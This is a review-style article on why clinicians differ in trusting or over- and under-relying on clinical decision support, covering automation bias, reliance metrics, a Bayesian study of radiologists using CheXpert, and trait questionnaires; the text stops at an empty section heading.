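# Individual differences in trusting or distrusting automated advice, and how to personalise clinical decision support to them

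## What it means to trust or distrust a clinical decision support system

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact, a score for the risk of sepsis, a suggested diagnosis or an answer from a language model. Some clinicians follow advice that others reject, partly because of differences between the clinicians themselves. A clinician who accepts advice too readily will sometimes act on the software's mistakes, and one who rejects it too readily will lose the software's help when it is right.

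The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

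Suppose one radiologist enters the system's wrong suggestion as her own reading, while a colleague overrules it on the same image. The colleague may have more experience, which clearly helped in this study. But the most experienced group still got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong, and experience cannot explain a difference between two readers who have practised for the same number of years. The first reader may trust machines in general, she may have come to trust this system after ten good suggestions, or she may be tired. She might also have misread the image without any help, in which case trust did not cause the error.

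### From drug alerts to language models

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. When a doctor orders a drug, for example, the software checks it against the patient's other prescriptions and warns of any listed interaction. Some warnings require a response before the doctor can continue, while other systems stay in the background until someone consults them. Risk scores combine many measurements, and image-reading software marks a suspected lesion or proposes a grade. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 review of how such systems enter clinical practice, covers both risk scores for predicting which inpatients will deteriorate and software that judges bone maturity from X-rays of children's hands. Language models answer questions in prose or draft text for the clinician to check.

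Research has concentrated on diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 covered diagnostic interpretation, 26 treatment decisions, 20 screening and triage, and 11 administrative work (a few studies fell into more than one category). Clinicians' own use may also be shifting towards diagnosis. *AI and clinicians growing together* (2026) compared a survey from 2020 with one from 2025. Dose calculation and prognosis featured most in the earlier answers, and diagnosis and investigation in the later ones, but the two surveys drew on different samples.

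Accepting advice means different things for different kinds of advice. A drug alert warns against a decision the doctor has already made. If she accepts it, she changes her mind, and if she does not, the system logs an override, a decision not to follow the advice. A suggested diagnosis may appear before she has formed any view, in which case her acceptance does not show what she would have decided alone. A further worry with language models is that their fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than its content warrants. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly.

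### Trust and reliance

People use "trust" to mean both a feeling and the behaviour that follows from it, and many researchers once did the same. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definitions later researchers have widely adopted, separates the two. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, so a doctor who can check a sum at a glance hardly needs to trust the calculator. Reliance is what the person does with the advice. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude inclines the person towards an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow.

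Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust of a system. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom engaging it takes more effort than it saves. On a ward, a registrar might think highly of the hospital's sepsis score but never open it because a patient is collapsing in front of her. Her colleague might consider most interaction alerts to be noise, yet switch to another drug because justifying an override would take longer. Anyone reading the hospital's log would wrongly conclude that she distrusts the score and he trusts the alerts. Pilots' actions have also differed from what they said they would do. In one aviation study, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only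 have reduced its power to idle.

Clinical research has nonetheless mostly measured trust as an attitude. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust explicitly. Of these, 41 used self-reports such as questionnaires, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 checked whether trust matched the system's correctness. Strong and colleagues warn that clinicians' stated trust can differ from how much they rely on a system, but the measures varied too much to show how far or in which direction. If a training course raises clinicians' reported trust, that is weak evidence that they will use the advice better.

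More trust is not always better. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds this, and distrust when it falls short. By these definitions, a radiologist who has little trust in a poor program does not distrust it, because her trust matches its capability. They also describe resolution, which is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when a doctor has the same middling faith in an excellent tool and a bad one. Specificity is the degree to which trust depends on the particular function and moment. A doctor with specific trust might accept a program's interaction warnings, double-check its dosing for patients with kidney disease, and take more care on the day after a software update. A single rating of "trust in the system" does not show how calibrated, well resolved or specific that trust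 is.

Küper and colleagues (2025) extend the standard from attitudes to behaviour in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In their experiment with dermatologists, appropriate reliance means that a physician accepts the system's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

### Following too much and following too little

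Automation bias is the habit of giving automated advice more weight than it deserves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which attributes the bias to people saving effort by treating the machine's cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

The habit produces errors of commission, in which the person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the machine gives no warning and the person misses the problem. Many clinical examples of commission involve electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity and often print an interpretation beside the trace. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted the machine's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm,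 in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. As an example of omission, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, an article on data-protection law, recounts a mammography study in which doctors took no action on abnormalities the software had failed to mark. When an image was ambiguous, they took the lack of a prompt as reassurance that the patient needed no further examination. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because the log has no entry when there was no advice to accept or override.

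A person prone to commission errors may not be equally prone to omission errors, and experiments have differed in which error was more common. Goddard (2012), in the doctoral thesis *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, reports two aviation experiments by Skitka and colleagues with more commission errors than omission errors, and one by Mosier and colleagues with omission errors at 55% and no commission errors.

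Complacency, which means slack monitoring of a machine that has worked well so far, overlaps with omission. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks on hand, and their shift is ending. Some researchers regard complacency and automation bias as two aspects of one phenomenon. Distinguishing them is useful in practice because Goddard found that training reduced complacency more clearly than it reduced automation bias.

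Disuse, by contrast, is the term that Lee and See take from Parasuraman and Riley for rejecting what automation can do. They give the example of paper-mill operators who refused automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. Under-reliance means that a clinician rejects a single piece of correct advice, and over-reliance means that a clinician accepts a single piece of wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is narrower than disuse or under-reliance, because it means rejecting an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person. A surgeon who ignores a correct risk score, but would also have ignored a colleague's warning, shows under-reliance without algorithm aversion.

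People tend to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. Strong and colleagues found clinical studies in which trust collapsed after users saw the system err, even though it was still performing as expected. Yet other experiments have found that people prefer advice from an algorithm, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. Goddard cites work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants favoured an automated aid over a human one. These findings may be compatible if people at first expect a machine to be nearly perfect and then judge it harshly when it falls short.

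### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation, as *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* notes, and transport accidents show why. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Medicine had early automation too, in electrocardiographs that printed their own interpretations, and by 1995 Hillson and colleagues were testing whether a wrong interpretation misled doctors who read it.

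*Automation bias*, a systematic review of 74 studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), established the subject in medicine. Its best-known result is that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, compared with having no advice. That estimate is now dated, and according to Goddard's thesis it pools only four studies, published between 1995 and 2009, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 44%. Three of the studies concern electrocardiograms and carry 87% of the statistical weight. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten infusion orders, which are hardly advice in the ordinary sense.

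The ratio compares clinicians given wrong advice, who erred in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), with those without it, who erred in 172 of 407 (42%). Many of the clinicians who agreed with the wrong advice would therefore probably have made the same error anyway. For this reason, Goddard thought a clearer measure was the "negative consultation", in which a clinician has the right answer, sees the advice and changes to a wrong one. In four studies without a control group, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, by Friedman and colleagues, clinicians who consulted the software changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 6% of cases and from a wrong one to a right one in 12%, so the software was worth having despite some harm.

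Goddard also conceded that few studies had aimed to examine automation bias, and that most had found it while studying something else. Drug alerts are among the most common forms of decision support, but no one had studied the bias in electronic prescribing until Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) did so in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. A pooled ratio also cannot show how the errors are distributed among clinicians. An increase of 26% could mean that every clinician made slightly more errors, or that a few followed the system blindly while the rest largely ignored it.

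### Three layers of trust, and traits against states

To explain why trust varies, Hoff and Bashir (2015) examined 127 experiments from 101 papers in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, and sorted the variation into three layers. The first, dispositional trust, is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust in robots, calls this propensity to trust, meaning a readiness to trust that a person has before any experience of the particular machine. Researchers have linked it to factors including age, culture and personality.

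Situational trust is specific to one occasion. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, it depends on the circumstances of the task, the system's behaviour in those circumstances and the user's self-confidence at the time; *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* adds mood, engagement and fatigue. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides it into an initial part, which exists before first use and may rest on reputation or on similar products, and a dynamic part, which forms during use. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), a senior cardiologist described dynamic trust, withholding full trust until a system had proved safe "in our patients and in our hospital". Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built dynamic trust with their ten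 correct suggestions.

Dispositional trust is a trait, a relatively lasting characteristic on which people differ. Situational trust is a state that passes with the occasion. Learned trust is between the two, since it can last for years but can also be lost after one bad error. The kind of trust that led the radiologist to accept the wrong category makes a considerable difference to how she will treat later advice. If she trusts machines in general, she will also tend to trust other software at another hospital. If the ten good suggestions persuaded her, her trust is specific to that product. If she was tired, she may overrule the same suggestion tomorrow.

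Even a trait is only relatively stable. Lee and See cite Rotter's questionnaire on trust in other people, on which scores taken seven months apart correlated at 0.56. People who scored higher than others the first time tended to do so again, but with many exceptions. Lee and See also cite McKnight and colleagues, who argued that a predisposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship develops. If this holds for software, a clinician's general attitude to machines should matter more in the first week with a new system than after a year.

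People may also differ in how much their trust changes. Lee and See report several studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially with the capability of the automation, while others' changed little. Two clinicians could thus have the same average trust in a system even though only one of them adjusts her trust as the system's performance changes.

A disposition to rely also differs from a propensity to trust. It is a relatively lasting tendency to act on automated advice more, or less, than others do in the same situation, and it need not come from a fondness for machines. A junior doctor may be wary of software in general and still follow its advice more often than her colleagues do, because she is even warier of her own judgement.

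## How to measure reliance that is too high or too low

A junior doctor who accepts nearly everything a program suggests may be relying on it too much, or she may have reached the same answers by herself. Researchers usually separate these possibilities by having people decide twice. The participant studies a case and commits to an answer, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, because the person receiving the advice still makes the decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, 20 of which used this design. Almost all of them recruited laypeople, so the measures are better established than any typical values for clinicians.

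Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice may reduce over-reliance but can also produce under-reliance, as Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues note in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*. A two-step experiment may therefore make a doctor look more independent than she is on a ward, where the advice may come first.

### How far the advice moves someone

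When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the software puts it at 60%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so her weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the software and 1 if she had adopted its figure. The measure is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate, because the gap between them, which is the denominator, is then zero. It also ignores direction, so she would still have scored 0.25 if she had reacted against the software and lowered her estimate to 10%.

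For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent is the switch rate:

switch rate = switches to the system's answer ÷ initial disagreements with the system

The switch rate counts only cases where the clinician first disagreed with the system, because a clinician who agreed from the start had nothing to switch. The agreement rate, the share of all final decisions that match the system's, also includes cases of initial agreement, so it can be high simply because the clinician and the system are both good at the task. Neither the switch rate nor the weight of advice takes into account whether the advice was right, so neither can show that someone relies too much or too little.

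### Good switches and bad ones

When a clinician and the system disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) score the clinician separately on each kind of disagreement. Relative AI reliance is the share of disagreements with a correct system in which she switches to its answer, and relative self-reliance is the share of disagreements with a mistaken system in which she keeps her own. Raees and Papangelis found these measures in about half of the experiments. They define the over-reliance rate as the share of all disagreements in which she gives up a correct answer for the system's wrong one.

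Suppose two clinicians each disagree with a system 100 times, and the system is right in 70 of those cases. Clinician A switches to the system's advice in 57 of the 70 cases where it is right and in 3 of the 30 where it is wrong, while clinician B switches in 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30.

| Measure | Formula | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | switches ÷ disagreements | 60/100 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
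| Over-reliance rate | switches to wrong advice ÷ disagreements | 3/100 = 3% | 18/100 = 18% |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice ÷ (switches to right advice + refusals of right advice) | 57/70 = 81% | 42/70 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | refusals of wrong advice ÷ (refusals of wrong advice + switches to wrong advice) | 27/30 = 90% | 12/30 = 40% |
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ disagreements | 84/100 = 84% | 54/100 = 54% |

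(Readers who look up the formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix should know that it contains two misprints. The weight of advice is upside down there, and the numerator of relative self-reliance includes both kinds of case, which would give everyone 100%.)

A hospital that counted only acceptances would see no difference between these clinicians. But B switches in 60% of disagreements, whether the system is right or wrong. Her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance therefore add up to about 100%, as they would for anyone who switched at random. A's add up to 171%, so she can evidently tell good advice from bad.

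Telling B to be more sceptical would make her less accurate. If she switched in 30% of disagreements instead of 60%, still at random, she would accept 9 wrong suggestions instead of 18. But she would also reject more good ones, and her right answers would fall from 54 to 42. Unless she learned to tell good advice from bad, she would do best to accept everything and get 70 right. A single rate therefore cannot measure both how readily a clinician switches and how well she chooses when to switch.

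For the same reason, matching the acceptance rate to the system's accuracy is not enough. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe a widely accepted standard that people should follow a system about 80% of the time if it is right 80% of the time. Someone who switched in 70 of these 100 disagreements would meet the equivalent 70% standard. She could have got every case right by accepting only the 70 correct suggestions, or only 40 right by accepting all 30 wrong suggestions and 40 correct ones.

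Published over-reliance rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. According to Mikhaylova and colleagues, the most common measure divides the number of wrong suggestions a person accepted by the number of all cases, including those on which the person and the system agreed from the start. Suppose the 100 disagreements came from 500 cases, and B and the system gave the same wrong answer in 20 of the other 400. If B left those 20 answers unchanged, she accepted wrong advice in 38 of 500 cases, a rate of 7.6%. Her rate is 18% among the 100 disagreements and 60% among those in which the system was wrong.

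The 20 shared errors are also hard to classify. B would have made them without any advice, so it seems harsh to call them over-reliance, and Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out. But leaving them out can hide harm. A radiologist who has misread an image may become more confident when the software agrees, and may then cancel the scan that would have corrected her. Her answer stays the same, so none of the measures in the table would detect the effect.

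Diagnoses with more than two possible answers also fit the scheme poorly. If a doctor suspects pneumonia, the software suggests heart failure, and the patient has a clot in the lung, the doctor is wrong whether they switch to the software's answer or keep their own.

### Weighing the advice against one's own judgement

The switch measures record only whether a person takes the advice, regardless of how strong it is. A doctor has much more reason to change her mind when a reliable program puts the risk of pneumonia at 99% than when it puts the risk at 55%, but a switch counts the same in both cases. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, instead measure how much weight a person gives to the program's evidence and to her own.

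Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A 30% chance of disease means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how many times more often the evidence occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. If a program flags 80% of patients who have the disease and 20% of those who do not, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying 0.43 by 4 gives odds of 1.71, which is a probability of 63%.

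Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients with a 30% chance of disease, 30 have it. The program flags 24 of those 30 and 14 of the 70 without the disease, so 24 of the 38 flagged patients (63%) are ill.

People may give either kind of evidence too much or too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adopt a model from the economist David Grether, with a separate weight for each:

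log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI signal + d × log odds from the human's own information

The logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A person who follows Bayes' rule exactly has b = 1 and d = 1. If a clinician starts at 30% and gives her own information its proper weight (d = 1), a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves her to 39% if b is 0.3, 63% if b is 1, and 87% if b is 2.

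Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when b is greater than d, and automation neglect when b is less than d. A doctor can show automation bias in this sense without overrating the program, if she gives her own information too little weight. For example, a junior doctor who weighs the program's signal correctly (b = 1) but disregards her own information entirely (d = 0) ends at 80%, as if she had begun with no idea either way. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that many instances of over-reliance work like this. They liken it to base rate neglect, the error of judging by striking evidence and forgetting how likely the conclusion was beforehand. A doctor with b and d both at 0.5 shows neither automation bias nor automation neglect, but she gives all evidence too little weight and would end at 57%.

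The weights describe how advice changes a clinician's beliefs, but her decision also depends on how much worse she thinks it is to miss a disease than to treat a healthy patient. From radiologists' experimental recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which implies acting whenever the probability exceeds one third. Two clinicians who both start at 30% and end at 39% have given the program the same weight. But if one acts above a third and the other only above a half, the first will accept the program's warning and the second will override it.

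The model also shows a weakness in relative self-reliance. Suppose a clinician weighs all evidence perfectly and treats a patient when the probability exceeds 50%. Her 100 patients all start at 30%, so at first she would treat none of them. When the program flags 38, she rightly raises her estimate to 63% for each and decides to treat all 38. She is right about 24 and wrong about 14, so her relative AI reliance is 100% and her relative self-reliance is zero. By the usual definition she over-relied 14 times, although she could not have done better with the information she had. A low self-reliance score may therefore mean that a clinician ignored what she knew, or that she had no way to tell which advice was wrong.

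### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues applied the model to an experiment with 227 radiologists, most of whom they recruited through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. They used a slider to give the probability of each possible condition and, unless they had ruled the condition out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some readings came with the patient's clinical history, some with probabilities from an AI program called CheXpert, some with both and some with neither. The main results concern two broad categories, cloudiness in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

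To estimate b and d, the researchers needed each radiologist's opinion of the same case with and without the program. One group of 33 read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget it. Another 35 read each case first without the program and then with it. The estimates of b and d therefore come from 68 of the 227 radiologists.

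The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the program was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The participants used its predictions, which reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the program's by 18.3%, but this assistance did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. A statistical combination of the radiologists' readings and the program's would have been more accurate than 86% of the participants.

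In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, a clear case of automation neglect. With these weights, a radiologist who started at 30% and saw a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 would end at about 40% instead of 63%. The weights are central values for the group, and individual radiologists varied around them.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Underweighting the program's advice cannot explain everything that Agarwal and colleagues found. Assistance improved accuracy when the program was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the program was uncertain or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent. A radiologist who only underweights good evidence still adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but too little. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if she weighs her own information correctly, she never makes a worse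 decision with the program than without it.

They attribute the harm to a second error, which they call signal dependence neglect. The program's prediction is based on the same X-ray the radiologist reads, so it partly reflects what she has already seen. She should consider how much it adds to her own reading, but she treats it as independent evidence.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30%. The program's signal has a likelihood ratio of 4 across all patients. But the signal is mostly a response to the same shadow, and among patients who have such a shadow the ratio is only 1.2, so she should raise her estimate to 34%. If she treats the signal as independent of what she saw and uses the ratio of 4, she raises it to 63%, which is much further from the correct figure than her original 30%.

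Her estimate can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the program usually responds more strongly than it has here when patients with this kind of shadow have the disease. Its weak signal is then slight evidence against disease, with a ratio of 0.8, and her estimate should drop to 26%. If she still reads the signal as a ratio of 4, she raises her estimate instead. Giving the signal too little weight makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. With b at 0.3, her estimate still rises to 39%.

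The radiologists behaved much like this. When the program gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, whereas a person following Bayes' rule would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by the predicted effect of double counting. In 22.5% of readings, it was predicted to move the radiologist the wrong way, and the program's help increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 25.1%, the radiologist was predicted to move the right way without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. In the other 52.4%, the radiologist was predicted to move the right way but might overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses almost cancel, which explains the lack of an average benefit.

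The evidence for double counting is good but not conclusive. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models, and the one in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted much better than the others. They had not registered this comparison in advance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) first issued the study as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a series without peer review. The finding of automation neglect is more secure than that of double counting, but the estimate of its size is not. In a model where radiologists allow for the overlap, b rises to 0.53, still well below d, which is 1.02.

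These results seem to conflict with those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists followed wrong suggestions in large numbers. But Dratsch and colleagues supplied a definite category and had built up the system's credibility with ten correct answers, while CheXpert supplied probabilities, and these differences may have mattered. The measures also differ. A radiologist who counts the same shadow twice may exchange a right answer for a wrong one, which the over-reliance rate records as over-reliance even if her b is far below her d. Advising her to trust the program less would not correct the mistake, because she needs to recognise when its output repeats her own reading.

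Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid both errors, most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist using the program.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Researchers can calculate the weight of advice, the switch rate and the agreement rate without knowing the correct answer, but they need it for every measure of whether someone relies too much or too little. They also need it for b and d, because how much weight a signal deserves depends on how often it is right. Clinicians often never learn the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test. Apart from imaging, for example, only surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged.

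When a good test exists, whether the patient gets it often depends on the decision being studied. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Suppose the software warns of a lung tumour. If the radiologist accepts the warning, she orders a scan, and the hospital soon learns whether the software was right. If she rejects it, the patient goes home, and a missed tumour may be found years later at another hospital or not at all. The hospital's records would then contain most of the false warnings she accepted but few of the true warnings she rejected, so she would seem to rely on the software too much even if she actually relied on it too little.

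An expert panel avoids this problem because the experts can judge every case, whatever the first radiologist decided. But the choice of experts can change the result. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis using the other participants' averaged readings as the standard instead of those of the five specialists. The two standards agreed on about 89% of cases, yet the program went from outperforming 78% of the radiologists to outperforming between 43% and 48%. Assistance had no average benefit under either standard, so that finding is firmer than the program's superiority to most radiologists.

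Mikhaylova and colleagues propose judging the clinician's reasoning when nobody can check the outcome. An assessor would ask whether the clinician combined the program's signal with what she already knew, as Bayes' rule prescribes. The assessor would not need to know whether this patient had the disease, but would need to know how often the program flags patients who have it and how often it flags patients who don't. Somebody has to measure those rates on other patients whose diagnoses are certain, and the rates may not hold in a different clinic.

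## Traits that incline people to trust or distrust machines

Measuring how much a clinician over-relies or under-relies on automated advice takes many cases with known answers, which hospitals rarely have. Psychologists have therefore looked for traits that predict who will rely too much or too little, and have written questionnaires, each taking a few minutes, to measure most of them. Much of the evidence comes from students and paid online participants, who are not treating patients and have little to lose from a bad decision.

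Many of the results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that the other accounts for. A trait that correlated at 0.5 with reliance would account for a quarter of the differences in reliance between people. Correlations between traits and reliance are usually much smaller than 0.5.

### Propensity to trust

The simplest approach is to ask people how much they trust machines in general. The psychologist Stephanie Merritt's 2011 questionnaire has six statements, such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Someone with a high score can be expected to need less evidence before following a new system's advice, and to check less carefully for mistakes.

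People's propensity to trust seems to affect how they see a system. *Trust in AI Revisited* describes a study by Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025) in which students' propensity to trust shaped how trustworthy they found ChatGPT. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, people who trusted AI more in general also intended more strongly to rely on the advice. A difference of one standard deviation in general trust went with a difference of 0.227 standard deviations in intended reliance (the standardised coefficient). Much of this relationship disappeared once the researchers allowed for how participants had judged the advice, so general trust may work largely by making the advice look better.

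How much people trust other people is a poor guide to how much they trust machines, so a doctor who trusts her colleagues may still be wary of decision support software. Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, gave 349 students Rotter's questionnaire on trust in other people and three questionnaires on trust in automation. Rotter's scores correlated at 0.11 with one of the three, at −0.14 with another, and not significantly with the third, Merritt's.

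Small changes in a questionnaire's wording may also matter. In an experiment with 55 people, researchers replaced the word "technology" with "automated agent" in an existing propensity questionnaire. Participants completed this and two other questionnaires, then played a betting game with a robot partner. Only the reworded questionnaire predicted both how trustworthy they found the robot and how they bet. The sample was small, and the result needs repeating.

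### Complacency potential

Complacency potential is a person's general tendency to monitor automation less than they should. Singh and colleagues published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale in 1993, and most later research has used it. One of its statements is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller", and others concern video recorders and library card catalogues. These statements are dated, and they measure approval of automation, which doesn't necessarily make people monitor it less, since a pilot can think highly of the autopilot and still watch it closely.

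The AICP-R, a revised scale, has ten statements, most of them about what people do with automation when they are busy. Responses from 475 online participants separated the statements into two groups. One group is about handing work over ("Automation should be used to ease people's workload"), and the other is about checking the automation ("Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time"). Scores on the two groups correlated at only 0.14, so a person's willingness to delegate a task is a poor predictor of whether she will monitor it afterwards. In a clinic, the handing-over score might predict whether a doctor opens an optional tool, and the checking score might predict whether she notices that the tool has missed something.

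The same participants said how often they would monitor various systems, such as a self-driving car, if they were very busy. Those who considered monitoring a waste of time said they would do less of it, with a correlation of −0.38. The correlation was −0.15 for propensity to trust, −0.08 for the 1993 scale and −0.07 for the handing-over statements. The correlation was strongest for the checking statements, but these nearly repeat the outcome question, and nobody in the study had a real system to monitor.

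### The perfect automation schema

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in 2002 that some people approach automation with a schema, or set of expectations, that it will be perfect, and that these people lose the most trust when it errs. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) divided this idea into two parts and provided questionnaire items for each. People with high expectations agree that "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions", and people who show all-or-none thinking agree that "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken".

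In two studies, participants answered questions about their expectations of automation and their all-or-none thinking about it, then worked with an automated aid that made mistakes and reported their trust in it. All-or-none thinking, the belief that a system either works perfectly or doesn't work, was associated with a loss of trust after the errors, but high expectations were not. Disappointment alone therefore doesn't explain why some people abandon a system after one mistake. For example, two doctors might both expect a sepsis alert to be right 95% of the time. When it is wrong, one counts the error among the expected 5%, while the other decides that the alert doesn't work.

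Later findings on the schema are less consistent. In three other studies, one of them with F-16 pilots whose aircraft had a system for avoiding collisions with the ground, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, while all-or-none thinking made no difference. This fits the earlier result if expectations affect how much people trust a system and all-or-none thinking affects how quickly they stop trusting it. But the questionnaire may be flawed. Huber and colleagues had found that its two parts were nearly separate, whereas among the 475 online participants they correlated at 0.60. The answers within each part also agreed with one another too little. Internal consistency, which measures this agreement and normally lies between 0 and 1, was 0.69 for high expectations and 0.64 for all-or-none thinking, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

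It is also uncertain whether people judge only machines this harshly. In an experiment that presented the same kind of support as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice, participants trusted the expert most and the novice least, but after failures they forgave all three to a similar degree. A doctor who stops trusting a program after one error may lose trust in a new registrar just as quickly.

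### Need for cognition and open-minded thinking

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) measured it with three statements, including "I would prefer complex to simple problems", which had an internal consistency of 0.88 among 455 participants. The trait should reduce over-reliance because automation bias is partly a way of saving effort. People who like working things out will tend to solve the case themselves, which makes them more likely to notice when the advice doesn't fit.

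*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people with a high need for cognition accepted less incorrect advice from AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with language models in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with a language model that argued for a particular answer, and then answered again. Those who scored highest on need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion.

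Some models in these experiments produced arguments for the right answer, though, and participants who weren't persuaded by them ended up with a wrong answer. People with a high need for cognition may therefore just switch answers less often, without being better at choosing when to switch.

Need for cognition does not seem to determine who uses AI, either. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) tested whether people who enjoy thinking would use AI less often on a set of tasks, and found no detectable difference (coefficient −0.07, p = 0.50). A four-item measure of attitudes to AI did predict use (coefficient 0.26). Perhaps a favourable attitude leads people to open the tool, and need for cognition affects how carefully they examine its output. If so, a hospital that counted only how often doctors consulted a language model would miss the effect of need for cognition.

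Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for evidence against one's own opinion and to give it a fair hearing. A typical questionnaire item is "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". Someone who loves thinking may still lack this trait and put her effort into defending her first diagnosis. Open-mindedness should make a clinician more willing to give up her own answer when the software has good grounds, and more likely to look for reasons to doubt the software after agreeing with it. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, it should raise both her relative AI reliance and her relative self-reliance, whereas stubbornness would raise the second and lower the first.

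### Personality, confidence and working memory

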